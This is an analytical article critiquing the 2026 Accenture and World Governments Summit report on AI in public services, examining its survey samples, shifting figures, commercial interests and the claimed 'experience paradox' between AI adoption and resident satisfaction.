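# The Accenture and World Governments Summit report on AI in government and its "experience paradox"

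## The report, its publishers and its main claim

*Getting to the Five-Star Review* (2026) is a report on how governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to deliver public services. The consulting company Accenture published it jointly with the World Governments Summit, a conference for governments held in Dubai, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The report draws on surveys in 14 countries of 7,250 residents (members of the public who use government services, citizens or not) and 4,100 frontline employees (public employees who deliver those services). Accenture and the summit argue that governments have adopted AI quickly but that satisfaction and service results have not kept pace. They call this the "experience paradox" and attribute it to governments using AI to automate old procedures when they should be redesigning their services.

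### Publication

Accenture had already published results from a survey of the same size in *Reimagining Public Services in the Age of AI* (Sisto, Darmon and colleagues, 2025), which its website dates to 20 November 2025. The company had surveyed 7,250 residents and 4,100 frontline employees in 14 countries online in March and April 2025. Because the numbers match, the joint report almost certainly uses the same survey, which would make its data about ten months old when the summit opened.

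The summit's listing of the joint report is dated 31 January 2026. The Dubai Media Office's *Guided by the vision of UAE President and Mohammed bin Rashid WGS2027* reports that the conference ran from 3 to 5 February, with more than 6,250 participants and over 60 heads of state and government and their deputies. According to the same announcement, the summit helped release 36 "strategic reports" with outside partners.

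Most of what the public learned about the findings came from Xavier Anglada, a managing director at Accenture, who gave interviews at the conference. Alzaabi (2026) published one of these interviews, *9 in 10 UAE residents view government services as 'fully seamless'*, in the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad on 4 February. Business Today's *Can India Challenge US & China In AI?* (2026) appeared a day later and named India as an emerging leader, although India is not among the 14 countries that Sisto and colleagues list. The fullest account, from Africanews on 12 February, included Anglada's remarks to Euronews. Digital Watch's *Government AI investment grows while public trust falters* gave a short summary. None of these articles quotes anyone from outside Accenture on whether the findings are sound.

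### The publishers and their interests

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, established the World Governments Summit in 2013. Its chairman, Mohammad Al Gergawi, has been the UAE's Minister of Cabinet Affairs since 2006, and the summit's *Our Leadership* page lists "ensuring the highest level of government performance" among his duties as minister. Under *Organization*, the summit's site describes it as "global, neutral, non-profit". It can hardly be neutral toward the UAE, since a serving cabinet minister runs it and the Dubai Media Office presents it as a project of the country's leadership.

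Accenture is a consulting and technology company with about 814,000 employees. Its *Fact Sheet* gives revenue of $74.2 billion for the year to August 2026, of which $15.2 billion, or 20%, came from its Health & Public Service group. The *Fact Sheet* also counts every G7 government as a client. *Public Services today for stronger communities tomorrow* describes Accenture's public-sector work, which includes citizen service design, workforce restructuring, back-office systems, cloud computing, security, data and AI. Its public-sector clients include tax authorities, social services, border agencies and public health bodies.

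Accenture sells both the redesign work that the report recommends and the faster processing that it treats as insufficient, so the company earns money whichever a government chooses, provided that the government keeps investing. In an announcement with the cloud computing company Amazon Web Services, Accenture promised AI case management that would help bring "faster benefit determinations". Morningstar's *Accenture, Google Team Up on Agentic AI Capabilities for Federal Agencies* (2026) described a joint offer to build AI agents into the core systems of US federal agencies. The summit's host country ranks near the top in the report.

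According to Gulf Today, the two publishers had released an earlier joint report in 2024 on government agencies' responsible use of generative AI, which produces text and images.

### The paradox and the three recommendations

The summit's listing states that "AI adoption is high, but measurable impact and satisfaction remain low." Press coverage presents two versions of the paradox. Africanews describes a gap between trends, with adoption accelerating while satisfaction and service impact fall behind. Digital Watch describes the automation of legacy systems (old software, or old procedures built around it, on which an agency still depends) outpacing the redesign of services. The second version explains the gap, and a reader could accept the gap but doubt the explanation. Results might lag because the tools are new, staff have had no training, or budgets have shrunk, and satisfaction might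 lag because people expect more than they used to. Sisto and colleagues at Accenture mention several of these pressures, opening their paper with budget constraints, growing backlogs and rising expectations.

As a remedy, the report recommends that governments use AI to anticipate what residents need, that they support their employees, and that they be open about how they use AI.

Anticipating needs means offering proactive services, which a government starts from data it already holds, before the resident applies. Supporting employees means training them to work with AI, giving them usable tools and clear rules, and letting them experiment. On openness, Africanews mentions public registers of algorithms, which list and describe the automated systems a government uses. Puri and Lee (2026) explain the reasoning for openness in *Reinventing Public Service*, an article that the two Accenture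 managers wrote as partner content for the publisher Global Government Forum. They write that residents who understand how AI supports a decision, without replacing human judgment, grow more confident in it.

According to the summit's listing, AI "delivers real impact only when used proactively to anticipate needs", to empower employees and with transparent design. To support the word "only", Accenture would have to compare agencies that follow this advice with similar agencies that do not, and measure what happens to their services. A single round of opinion surveys can show that good ratings and proactive services occur in the same countries, but not that one produces the other.

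The advice also changed between November and February, although the survey stayed the same. In November, Sisto and colleagues recommended a single digital entry point organised around life events such as starting a business, AI that resolves simple cases and routes difficult ones to people, and continuous training for staff. The joint report in February keeps the recommendation on training. However, residents using a better entry point would still have to go there and ask for something, and the idea that the government should act before anyone asks is largely new in the February report.

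### Speeding up and redesign

Anglada told Alzaabi that governments often use AI "to speed up old processes instead of reinventing services altogether". He gave the example of child benefits, which a government could deliver before anyone requests them.

In a country that pays a child benefit, the parents of a newborn typically register the birth with one office and apply for the benefit at another. They have to know that the benefit exists, find the form, copy out details that the registry already has and attach the birth certificate. A caseworker reads the claim, asks for whatever is missing, checks the rules and releases the payment.

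Speeding up means using AI to do the same steps of this process faster. A program reads the form and the certificate, picks out the names and dates in seconds and flags a missing signature, so the caseworker gets through more claims in a day. This helps the office, and perhaps the parents too if reading was what delayed the claim. But parents still have to fill in the same form, and those who never hear of the benefit won't claim it.

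Redesign means changing which steps a service has, who does them, or whether the resident must act at all. Here the parents don't have to make a claim, because the registry sends the birth record to the benefit office as soon as they register the child. The benefit office checks the family's entitlement against data the state already holds, pays the money into an account on file, and writes to the parents with the amount and a way to correct mistakes. In a more limited redesign, the office could send the parents a form with the known details filled in, so that they only have to confirm it.

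The fully redesigned version needs strikingly little AI, because matching a birth record to an address and a bank account is ordinary database work. The difficulties are that laws may forbid two offices to share records, records may disagree, and no office can check some entitlement rules without asking the family for information, such as what it earned last month. Anglada himself said that services could be proactive "if governments have the data", and buying more AI might not help an agency meet that condition.

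Real projects often redesign some parts of a service and leave others as they were. Sisto and colleagues describe an unnamed human services agency that had more than 30 phone numbers, long waits and callers who had to repeat themselves after each transfer. The agency merged more than 20 contact centres behind a single number, and speech recognition now routes nearly 90% of calls. The rate at which callers gave up fell by 23%. This counts as a redesign of how people reach the agency, since a machine now does the sorting that callers and staff used to do. But residents must still call, and Sisto and colleagues describe no change to the casework that follows.

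### Adoption, use, results and satisfaction

Coverage of the report tends to treat four things as one. Adoption is whether an agency has put AI in place. Use by staff is whether employees work with it and know how to. Service results include how soon a family gets its money and whether the amount is right. Satisfaction is what residents think of the service. Each can change without the next changing. A benefit office may install a program that reads claims and find that caseworkers ignore it. Caseworkers may use it daily while payments go out no sooner, because a later check takes just as long as before. Payments may also speed up while parents still dislike the form.

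The published figures cover these four things unevenly. Some appear in Accenture's November paper, which predates the joint report, and others are known from press coverage in February 2026.

| What it concerns | Figure | November 2025 paper | Press coverage, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 70% of agencies "advanced" in implementing AI | Sisto and colleagues | Alzaabi, as "more than 70%" that say they have adopted AI |
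| Staff | 35% of agencies training staff for AI | Sisto and colleagues | Africanews |
| Staff | Employees who feel empowered, down from 87% to 73% in three years | – | Africanews |
| Results | 28% of agencies with improved outcomes | Sisto and colleagues | Alzaabi |
| Satisfaction | Residents who call digital experiences mostly or always good, up from 44% in 2022 to 59% | Sisto and colleagues | – |
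| Satisfaction | 45% of residents with complaints about digital services | – | Africanews; Alzaabi |
| Trust | 47% of residents who trust their government to use AI responsibly | Sisto and colleagues | Africanews |

The February coverage also introduced the AI Proactivity Index, Accenture's measure of how well governments use AI to anticipate needs, support staff and build trust. Africanews names the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Singapore among the strongest performers, but none of the February articles gives a country's score. The few survey figures for individual countries, such as the UAE and Japan, come from Alzaabi.

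Sisto and colleagues derived even the 28% for improved outcomes from frontline employees' answers, and nothing in the table measures a service itself. A newspaper reader could easily mistake the 28% for the share of agencies with shorter queues or fewer errors. The row for staff covers training and a feeling of empowerment, which both affect whether employees use AI, but neither Africanews nor Alzaabi gives the share who do.

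The paradox looks weakest on satisfaction, which rose from 44% to 59% in three years. That is a large rise, and Accenture has presented it as good news. On the day that Africanews reported satisfaction lagging behind AI spending, Puri and Lee wrote that most residents now view government digital experiences positively. The February coverage omits the rise and leads with the 45%, whose views it describes in two ways. Africanews reported that these residents said digital services "still need improvement", which a satisfied user might also say. In the Aletihad interview, Anglada said they found the services "frustrating or confusing", which is a much harsher judgment.

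Accenture could reply that adoption has risen even faster than satisfaction. That may be true, but checking it requires a figure for AI adoption in 2022, the year of Accenture's earlier survey, and neither Sisto and colleagues nor the February articles give one.

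## How the survey was done and what residents said

Accenture's two online surveys in spring 2025 covered residents and frontline public service employees, according to a short note at the end of the November paper by Sisto and colleagues. The residents regularly dealt with government services and lived in Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Spain, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. The employees worked in ten branches of the public service, including tax, social services, border control, public health and postal services.

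All fourteen countries are rich. Half are in western Europe and none is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, although Sisto and colleagues write that they span "all regions". When Anglada told Alzaabi that 45% of residents "globally" have complaints about digital services, he meant residents of these countries.

### What Accenture left out

The November paper does not report how Accenture recruited its respondents, whether it set quotas for age, sex or income, whether it weighted the answers, or how many people it questioned in each country. For an online survey of 5,010 people in April 2019, the company did name its partner and give a minimum age of 18 and a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points.

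Publications on single countries give some of the missing sample sizes. NASCIO and Accenture's *Harnessing GenAI to Elevate the Citizen Experience* (2025), a joint report with the association of US state chief information officers (CIOs), uses answers from 1,000 American residents and 300 government workers, which Accenture collected in the same two months. For the UK, Government Transformation's *New research reveals how AI could reinvent UK public services* reports a sample of 750 residents and 500 employees. Subtracting both countries from the totals leaves 5,500 residents and 3,300 employees, which is exactly enough for eleven samples of 500 residents and 300 employees. Twelve countries remain, but Accenture may have treated Belgium and Luxembourg as one, since its list of countries is alphabetical except that Luxembourg comes straight after Belgium.

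If these sizes are right and Accenture did not weight the answers, the UAE counts as much as Japan in every overall percentage, although Japan has about ten times as many people. A figure such as "59% of residents" would then be an average across the samples, not the share of all people in the fourteen countries.

Accenture probably recruited its 7,250 respondents from opt-in online panels, as companies that survey many countries online usually do. Members of these panels volunteer to answer surveys, typically for a small payment. A random sample of the same size would have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence, or about 4.4 points for a country with 500 respondents. Those margins don't account for differences between volunteers and everyone else, and surveying more volunteers doesn't remove those differences. Accenture's *Public service experience through a new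 lens*, the Canadian edition of its 2022 study, acknowledges in an endnote that an online survey favours people who have internet access and are comfortable filling out digital forms. Those people probably also find government websites easier to use than others do, so the 2025 survey may well overstate how content the public is with digital services.

Because the survey was limited to regular users, respondents could draw on recent experience to tell Accenture which parts of a website or form cause trouble. They would know less about people who qualify for a service but never use it. Parents who have never heard of a child benefit would be in the sample only if they dealt regularly with another office, yet they would gain the most from a payment that arrives without a claim.

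The survey took place in spring 2025, before governments could buy the much more capable AI systems available by late 2026. Even the systems available that spring had reached few members of the public, at least in the United States. NASCIO and Accenture asked 48 state CIOs in April and May 2025 how far they had got with generative AI in services for residents. Only 6% reported mature, large-scale use, while half were running pilots or isolated projects, and most of the tools were for employees. American residents were therefore probably rating websites, phone lines and offices that used little or no generative AI, so their answers are weak evidence on whether it improves a service.

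### What residents complained about

Accenture asked residents for the top three issues they face when using digital government services. Sisto and colleagues published the results in full.

| Issue | Share of residents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty navigating government websites or platforms | 49% |
| Preference for in-person services | 43% |
| Mistrust of technology, or concerns about privacy and security | 43% |
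| Lack of digital skills | 25% |
| Lack of digital services in the region | 19% |
| Language barriers or lack of accessibility features | 18% |
| No high-speed internet | 15% |
| No digital devices | 13% |
| Other | 8% |
| No barriers | 22% |

The percentages for the nine issues add up to 233%, and 78% of residents named at least one, so those residents named almost exactly three each on average. The average would almost certainly be lower if people had been free to name one or two. The form therefore probably required three answers from anyone who did not tick "no barriers", so a resident with only one real complaint would have had to name two more. Navigation is still clearly the most common problem, since 49% of residents put it among their three issues and random choices would have given each issue about 26%. But some of them may find it only a minor nuisance, which Sisto and colleagues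 do not mention when they write that nearly half of residents have difficulty navigating government websites.

Some residents named a problem but were still satisfied overall. In the same survey, 59% called their digital experiences "mostly" or "always" good and 78% named an issue, so at least 37% must have done both.

Failed online tasks also create work for the agency. In a separate 2024 survey of 8,439 Australians, Accenture asked what people did when they couldn't complete a task online. It found that 32% called the contact centre, 24% went to an office and 21% gave up.

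Two other well-known figures from the 2025 survey appear to concern all government services, including those on paper and by phone. Only 41% of residents found government "processes and interactions" intuitive, and 40% said that people do not know where to start. Not knowing where to start is not an option in the question on digital services. In the American results, NASCIO and Accenture discuss it under a separate question about access to government services in general. But on the web page for their paper, Sisto and colleagues present the 40% as residents who do not know where to start with digital services.

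NASCIO and Accenture found that American residents' most common complaint, shared by 47%, was that getting a service takes too long. Only 19% of state CIOs listed this as a top concern. Most of the CIOs believed residents were mainly confused about how and where to begin. The residents' complaint complicates the joint report's advice, because Accenture treats speeding up services as the lesser use of AI. An agency might still need to redesign a service to make it faster, if the delay comes from the number of steps rather than how long each one takes.

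Many residents also want to deal with a person. In the United States, 63% preferred in-person service even if they had to wait longer, while 25% preferred a faster interaction with AI. Government Transformation reports that 87% of UK residents want access to a person for complex cases. Puri and Lee give a cross-country figure of 83% as if it were current, but Sisto and colleagues attribute it to Accenture's 2022 study.

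The survey question behind the 45% of residents who criticise digital services is not public. Africanews and Alzaabi word the result differently and neither gives the question, while the World Governments Summit listing says only that "many residents" find the services frustrating. The figure also doesn't match any in the November paper, where 41% of residents did not call their digital experiences mostly or always good and 49% had trouble with navigation. Accenture may have asked another question that Sisto and colleagues did not report, or combined several answers into one score. Until the company explains the 45%, the 49% is the better figure to cite, because its question is public.

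### Satisfaction since 2022

The rise in good ratings from 44% to 59% counts against the claim that satisfaction lags. The share of residents who find government processes intuitive also rose, from 36% to 41%. Even the 45% may be an improvement, since Accenture's announcement of the 2022 results reported that 53% of respondents found it frustrating to access public services. If Anglada's phrase "frustrating or confusing" is close to what residents answered in 2025, frustration has fallen by about eight points.

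Changes of this size are too large to be due to chance. With random samples as large as Accenture's, even a difference of about two points between the two years would be unusual. But the 2022 and 2025 surveys covered different countries and, it seems, different kinds of residents.

| | 2022 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| When and how | March and April 2022, online | March and April 2025, online |
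| Residents | 5,500 | 7,250 |
| Public employees | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Countries | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, Spain, UK, US | The same ten, plus Belgium, Luxembourg, Saudi Arabia and the UAE |
| Type of resident | Consumers of varied age, gender and income, most of whom rarely deal with government | People who regularly deal with government |

The wording of the questions may also have changed. The 44% figure does not appear in the 2022 announcement or the Canadian edition. Sisto and colleagues published it three years later, citing the 2022 survey, but they do not print the question for either year.

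### The effect of the added countries

Saudi Arabia and the UAE could have pushed up the 2025 average, because residents there seem to rate their governments' services very highly. Accenture has not published a 2025 average for the original ten countries, so a rough calculation can only illustrate how much the two Gulf states might matter.

If all fourteen samples were the same size and 85% of residents in both Gulf states called digital services mostly or always good, the other twelve countries would average about 55%. An overall average of 59% requires the fourteen national percentages to total 14 × 59 = 826, and subtracting 2 × 85 = 170 for the Gulf states leaves 656 for the other twelve. Their 55% average is still 11 points above the 2022 figure of 44%, so most of the rise remains when the Gulf states are excluded.

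The 85% comes from Alzaabi's article, which gives it as the share of UAE residents who called government services "fully seamless". This is a different question, and Alzaabi gives no such figure for Saudi Arabia. A high value is plausible, at least for the UAE. Emarat Al Youm's *BCG report* (2026), an Arabic-language news article, says 89% of UAE respondents rated digital government services highly in a survey by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a competitor of Accenture's. The exact value hardly matters here, because the other twelve countries would still average 52% if every resident of the two Gulf states had answered positively. Using the sample sizes worked out above instead of equal ones also gives 55%.

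Belgium and Luxembourg were also new in 2025. If between 45% and 65% of answers there were positive, the original ten countries would average between 53% and 57%. The results for two of those ten are public. The UK's figure was 58%, according to Government Transformation, and StateScoop's *AI can help government speed through backlogs, new Accenture report claims* reports that nearly half of Americans described their experiences with online services as generally positive.

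The same calculation gives a very different answer for whether processes are intuitive.

| Measure | 2022, ten countries | 2025, fourteen countries | Assumed for the Gulf states | Implied for the other twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents: digital experiences mostly or always good | 44% | 59% | 85% | 55% |
| Residents: government processes intuitive | 36% | 41% | 85% | 34% |
| Employees: feel empowered | 87% | 73% | 90% | 70% |

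The share of residents who found government processes intuitive rose from 36% in 2022 to 41%, but this is poor evidence that government became easier to deal with outside the Gulf. If 71% or more of Gulf residents found processes intuitive, there was no improvement in the other twelve countries. If 85% did, the share in those countries would be 34%, slightly lower than in 2022. A Gulf figure that high is quite possible, since 85% of UAE residents called services "fully seamless".

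The added countries have the opposite effect on the employee figures. Alzaabi reports that 90% of public workers in the two Gulf states say they are encouraged to use AI effectively. If the same share felt empowered, the other twelve countries would average about 70%, and the fall would grow from 14 points to 17. This is also an illustration, because being encouraged to use AI is different from feeling empowered.

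Countries also differed a good deal in 2022. In Canada, 76% of public employees felt empowered. The figure was 81% in the United States, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, and 86% in the UK, as Horton reported in *People want easy-to-use government customer services* (2022). All three are below the ten-country average of 87%, so the figure must have been higher in some of the other seven. The average would therefore shift if Accenture changed the number of people it surveyed in each of the original ten, even if no employee felt any differently.

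### The effect of asking regular users

The change in the kind of resident surveyed could matter more than the change in countries. According to Accenture's 2022 announcement, most people deal with government less than once a year. In 2025 the company surveyed people who deal with it regularly, and its 2022 results suggest that they are keener on digital services. The Canadian edition reports that, globally, 70% of more frequent users wanted more digital dealings with government, compared with 39% of infrequent users.

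Accenture has not published separate 2022 satisfaction figures for the two groups, so this example uses assumed figures for each. If one in five respondents in 2022 was a regular user, and 56% of regular users and 41% of everyone else called digital services good, the overall figure would be the published 44%. A fair comparison would then be between the 56% of regular users in 2022 and the estimate of about 55% for 2025 outside the Gulf, which would show no rise. The 15-point gap in this example is about half the 31-point gap in how much the two groups wanted to do digitally.

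The difference could also be smaller than that, or in the opposite direction. People who often deal with government have more chances to encounter a broken form or a contradictory letter. NASCIO and Accenture describe the American respondents as residents who "identified as regularly interacting" with government, and someone who files a tax return once a year might well identify that way. Accenture could settle this by publishing the 2022 and 2025 answers of its regular users in the ten original countries.

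For now, Accenture's data suggest that satisfaction rose, but nobody outside the company can work out by how much. The published ratings show no fall.

### Whether 59% is low for the money

There could still be a paradox even if satisfaction went up. Governments have spent heavily on digital tools and AI, yet about four in ten regular users still do not call their digital experiences mostly or always good. On this reading, the problem is that satisfaction is too low for the money spent. This fits the summit's listing, which describes satisfaction as low but does not say it fell.

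Testing the "experience paradox" would require knowing how much governments spent and what rating that spending should have produced. Sisto and colleagues write that governments "have invested heavily in digital tools" but give no amounts. They also do not separate AI from ordinary websites, apps and payment systems, which could have raised satisfaction even if AI had no effect.

The standard for a good rating has also changed. In 2022 Accenture told governments that they "don't need to chase digital giants" and should focus on making services simple, humane and secure. In November 2025 Sisto and colleagues wrote that the public wants government to match the best private companies for ease, speed and dependability. The 59% rating looks worse against this much more demanding standard. But Sisto and colleagues report no private-sector score on the same question, so readers cannot tell how far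 behind governments are.

Accenture has published a much higher score for at least one government body. The Central Provident Fund Board, which runs Singapore's social security savings, moved its online services to the cloud, reorganised its procedures and retrained its staff. According to Accenture's 2022 study, user satisfaction was consistently around 90% afterwards. That score covers only one organisation's services, while the 59% is for digital government as a whole, where one bad experience with a tax form may lower the rating of everything else.

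## What public employees said and where the adoption figures come from

Employees' answers got worse between Accenture's two surveys, while residents' ratings rose. The share of employees who feel empowered fell from 87% in 2022 to 73% in 2025, as Africanews reported in *AI spending rising, citizen satisfaction lagging, report says* (2026). Sisto and colleagues found that the share who say they have the right tools and resources fell from 89% to 77%. They add that agencies are bringing in technology faster than they are training people to use it.

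The employee samples from the two years are more alike than the resident samples. Both surveys covered employees in the same nine branches of the public service, and the 2025 survey added only veterans' affairs. As with empowerment, including the two Gulf states may make the decline look smaller. If 90% of employees there said they had the right tools, the average for the other twelve countries would be about 75%.

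The fall in empowerment is less clearly related to AI. Accenture's 2022 announcement reported that 87% of government workers felt "empowered by their work", a phrase that covers the whole job. Accenture had surveyed them that spring, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pay, workload or job cuts could have lowered the figure by 2025. The US federal government was shrinking its workforce at the time, but only about 300 of the 4,100 employees surveyed were American, so even a 30-point drop among them would have lowered the overall figure by about two points.

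Another survey shows how much the wording of a question matters. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), which Google sponsored, uses answers from 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Castro's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) reported that 80% of them said AI feels empowering in their daily roles. An employee could agree with that and still feel powerless in an understaffed office.

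### What frontline staff can see

In the November paper, Sisto and colleagues report that 62% of employees said inefficient processes seriously hinder their main work, and 58% agreed that it is harder than ever to provide consistently excellent service. Employees estimated that 42% of their dealings with the public are simple queries, and 63% said checking a person's identity takes more than five minutes.

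A third of the public employees named a lack of suitably skilled staff as a top barrier to good service. On their web page, Sisto and colleagues write that these employees "recognize" that better service depends on "upskilling" (training). But an agency can lack skilled people because it pays too little or has frozen hiring, and training its current staff would not necessarily fix either problem.

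Employees were fairly hopeful about AI. Across the fourteen countries, 69% expected it to reduce their workload by automating repetitive tasks, and 65% believed it would help them improve customer service. American government employees were more cautious. According to StateScoop, 62% said AI could reduce their workload, but only one in five felt "very confident" that AI tools are reliable. NASCIO and Accenture found that slightly more than half had a positive view of AI's effect on their role, 32% felt encouraged to use it, and 28% used AI tools at least several times a week.

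The 32% figure for Americans is hard to reconcile with the figures Alzaabi published, which are 90% for the two Gulf states and "just 62%" for Japan. Alzaabi used Japan as an example of a country that lags, but its figure is almost twice the American one. Accenture may have asked two different questions, or counted only the strongest agreement in one case and any agreement in the other.

Accenture had good reason to question frontline staff, who often know things their managers don't. Public First found that where approved AI tools are scarce, 70% of enthusiastic AI users use AI for work tasks without their manager knowing. A survey of managers would miss that use. Senior officials may also be too optimistic. In a separate Accenture study that Sisto and colleagues cite, 96% of public service executives expected employees' routine tasks to shift significantly towards innovation within three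 years.

However, employees usually know little about their agency beyond their own jobs. A caseworker who handles child benefit claims knows how often the computer system fails and which documents parents forget, but may not know how long the average family waits for its money or what AI the agency uses in its payments department.

### How Accenture calculated the 70%, 35% and 28%

The joint report's argument rests largely on three percentages that Sisto and colleagues published in November. They wrote that 70% of agencies are "advanced in implementing AI technologies" but only 35% are training their workforce accordingly, and that "as a result" just 28% deliver improved outcomes through those tools.

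Sisto and colleagues explain in a footnote that the adoption figures come from an "AI maturity index", which they calculated from the answers of the 4,100 employees. They based the scores for training, tools and outcomes on answers about "AI-related skills, productivity tools, and innovation outcomes". Accenture did not survey agencies, examine their records or measure service results.

The phrase "innovation outcomes" also calls for caution. Sisto and colleagues don't print the questions, but innovation usually means new ideas and ways of working. An office could try many new ideas without shortening the wait for families. It could also shorten the wait just by hiring more caseworkers.

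Sisto and colleagues also don't explain how they converted employees' answers into figures about agencies. They may have counted each employee as one agency, so that "70% of agencies" means 70% of employees. A large postal service could then appear in the results dozens of times, and an agency would count as both advanced and not advanced if two of its employees disagreed. Or they may have averaged the answers for each branch in each country. With about 300 employees per country spread over ten branches, roughly 30 people would then represent all of Italy's tax offices, for example.

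Either method needs a cutoff for which scores count as "advanced" or "improved" before it can produce a percentage. If 28% of employees rated their agency's results four or five out of five and another 35% rated them three, lowering the cutoff from four to three would raise the reported share from 28% to 63%. The gap between 70% and 28% therefore depends partly on Accenture's cutoffs, which it has not published.

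The three percentages also don't show how much the groups of agencies overlap. Since 70% and 28% add up to less than 100%, possibly no agency with improved outcomes is advanced in AI. At the other extreme, every agency with improved outcomes is also advanced, in which case 40% of advanced agencies (28 ÷ 70) have improved outcomes, compared with the 28% in the headlines. The words "through those tools" in the November paper suggest something close to this second case.

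The claim that weak training causes poor results has the same problem. If training made no difference, 28% of the agencies that train their staff and 28% of those that don't would have improved outcomes, and the three published percentages would not change. Accenture could test its claim by publishing the share of each group with improved outcomes.

The 70% also looks high compared with other evidence on adoption. In the United States, 28% of frontline employees used AI tools several times a week (this is unrelated to the 28% for outcomes). The consulting company EY (2025) found that 12% of respondents in its survey of government organisations had adopted generative AI. The figures may all be correct, since Accenture's "tools" could include chatbots, older prediction software and perhaps programs with no AI in them.

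### How the wording changed

Between November and February, people at Accenture and journalists described the same three figures in increasingly concrete terms.

| Where | The 70% | The 35% | The 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sisto and colleagues, footnote | A score for tools, from employees' answers | A score for training, from employees' answers | A score for outcomes, from employees' answers |
| Sisto and colleagues, main text | Agencies "advanced in implementing AI technologies" | Agencies "upskilling their workforce accordingly" | Agencies "delivering improved outcomes" |
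| Anglada, quoted by Alzaabi | Agencies that "say they have adopted AI" | – | Agencies "seeing real improvements in service outcomes" |
| Africanews | – | Public entities that "offer structured upskilling for AI-enabled roles" | – |
| Puri and Lee | Agencies "advanced in implementation of tools" | Agencies "significantly upskilling their workforce" | Agencies that "seem to be delivering improved outcomes for residents" |

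Anglada's version changes the most. Accenture questioned agencies' employees, not the agencies themselves. Adopting AI is also a much lower standard than being advanced in it, and an agency with one chatbot could meet it. His phrase "real improvements in service outcomes" implies that someone had checked the services.

Puri and Lee word the claim more carefully, using "seem to be", but they add "for residents", although the footnote refers only to employees' answers about innovation. The World Governments Summit's listing describes AI's "measurable impact" as low. Accenture did not measure that impact, so the survey cannot show whether it is low.

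### Whether governments mostly speed up old processes

Anglada said that governments "often" use AI to speed up old processes, and Africanews says that "many entities" do this, but neither gives a percentage.

To measure how common this is, Accenture would have to ask employees what changed when their agency introduced AI. The agency might have dropped a form, merged two checks or started paying people who had not applied, or employees might just be following the same steps faster. Neither Sisto and colleagues nor the February articles report such a question.

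The published answers offer only indirect evidence that agencies put software on top of existing procedures. Some 77% of employees said the tools they use every day had changed in the past two years, yet employees still named inefficient processes among the top barriers to their work. They had made the same complaint three years earlier, in 2022, when Accenture listed inefficient or frequently changing processes among the biggest barriers to good service. This is consistent with agencies having kept their old procedures, but the tools include every kind of software, and an agency that had redesigned half its services would still have inefficient processes in the other half. The 2022 complaint about frequent change also suggests that some staff had seen too much redesign, or redesign done badly.

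Accenture does treat redesign as a separate topic elsewhere. Its study of organisations across the UK economy listed five areas in which companies and public bodies need to act to make AI work at scale, including redesigning workflows so that AI can carry out a process from end to end (Accenture, 2026). A similar question in the 2025 employee survey would have helped considerably in testing the claim about governments.

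Public First's measure of "embedding" comes closer, as it covers how far an organisation has built AI into everyday systems and processes. In organisations with high embedding scores, 61% of public servants reported benefits from using AI for advanced or technical work, compared with 17% in those with low scores. This doesn't separate speeding up a process from redesigning it either, because an agency can build AI thoroughly into a process that should not exist. If anything, the result suggests that employees can see benefits from AI in existing systems.

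The claim about speeding up is an inference from the gap between 70% and 28%. It is a reasonable guess, and Accenture's consultants may well have seen the pattern in their clients' offices, but the survey doesn't establish it. In November, Sisto and colleagues at Accenture blamed the 28% on a lack of training. In February, Anglada blamed it on old processes, although the data had not changed. Both explanations could be true, but several others would fit equally well.

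Many agencies may have had too little time to improve service with AI. Public First found in early 2026 that 74% of public servants used AI and that most of them had started within the past year. Accenture asked its questions in spring 2025, when many of these people had just started or had not yet started. An agency that introduces a new system usually spends the first months correcting errors and training staff, and service can get worse before it improves.

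The tools may also have been too weak. A caseworker who doesn't trust a program to read a birth certificate correctly has to read it too, so the program saves no work. Only a fifth of American government employees were very confident in the tools' reliability in 2025, so this double work was probably common. Better tools could narrow the gap without any redesign.

The evidence for poor training is somewhat stronger, since it doesn't come only from Accenture. Public First found that 37% of UK public servants had received some AI training, and 75% of those found AI easy to use. Where training was poor, 45% of public servants across the ten countries said that not knowing where to start limited their use of AI. But people who already like AI may be more likely to sign up for courses, so training probably helps less than it appears to.

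Finally, services may have improved in ways that frontline staff cannot see. If AI catches more duplicate payments, the savings appear in the accounts department. If a chatbot answers the easy questions, many residents get a quick answer, but phone staff are left with the difficult callers and their work gets harder. Sisto and colleagues advise agencies to track the time to a decision, the size of the backlog and the cost per contact. These figures, which have to come from agencies' records, would show whether results had improved.

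Accenture could narrow down the explanations by comparing agencies. If agencies need more time with AI, early adopters should report better results than recent ones. If old processes are the cause, agencies that redesigned a service should do better than agencies that adopted AI at the same time, with similar tools and training, but left the service unchanged.

### The estimate of staff departures

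Sisto and colleagues write that a stronger "workforce experience" can cut expected attrition, the share of staff who leave, from 20.6% to 9.7%. They obtained these numbers from a logit regression on the answers of the same 4,100 employees.

A logit regression is a standard statistical method for outcomes with two possible values, such as staying or leaving. It relates the probability *p* that a person leaves to other things known about that person:

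ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a characteristic or an answer, such as an employee's rating of the training from one to five. A computer finds the values of *a* and the *b*s that best fit the survey answers. An analyst can then enter a low and a high rating and compare the two probabilities the formula gives.

The odds of leaving are *p* / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of leaving. The odds are about 0.26 when the probability is 20.6% and about 0.11 when it is 9.7%. In Accenture's model, the odds of leaving for employees with the better experience are therefore about 0.41 times the odds for the others.

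How impressive this is depends on how much the experience has to improve. Sisto and colleagues don't publish the *x* variables they used or the two levels they compared. Suppose they used a single rating from one to five, and the 9.7% describes a jump from the lowest rating to the highest. Raising everyone from one to two would then cut expected departures only to about 17.2%. An agency could spend a lot on training and tools and improve the rating by only that one point.

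The word "cut" is also a problem, because Accenture questioned each employee only once and so could not have observed who later left. It almost certainly asked people how likely they were to leave, and many who say they might leave never do. The survey also misses everyone who had already quit.

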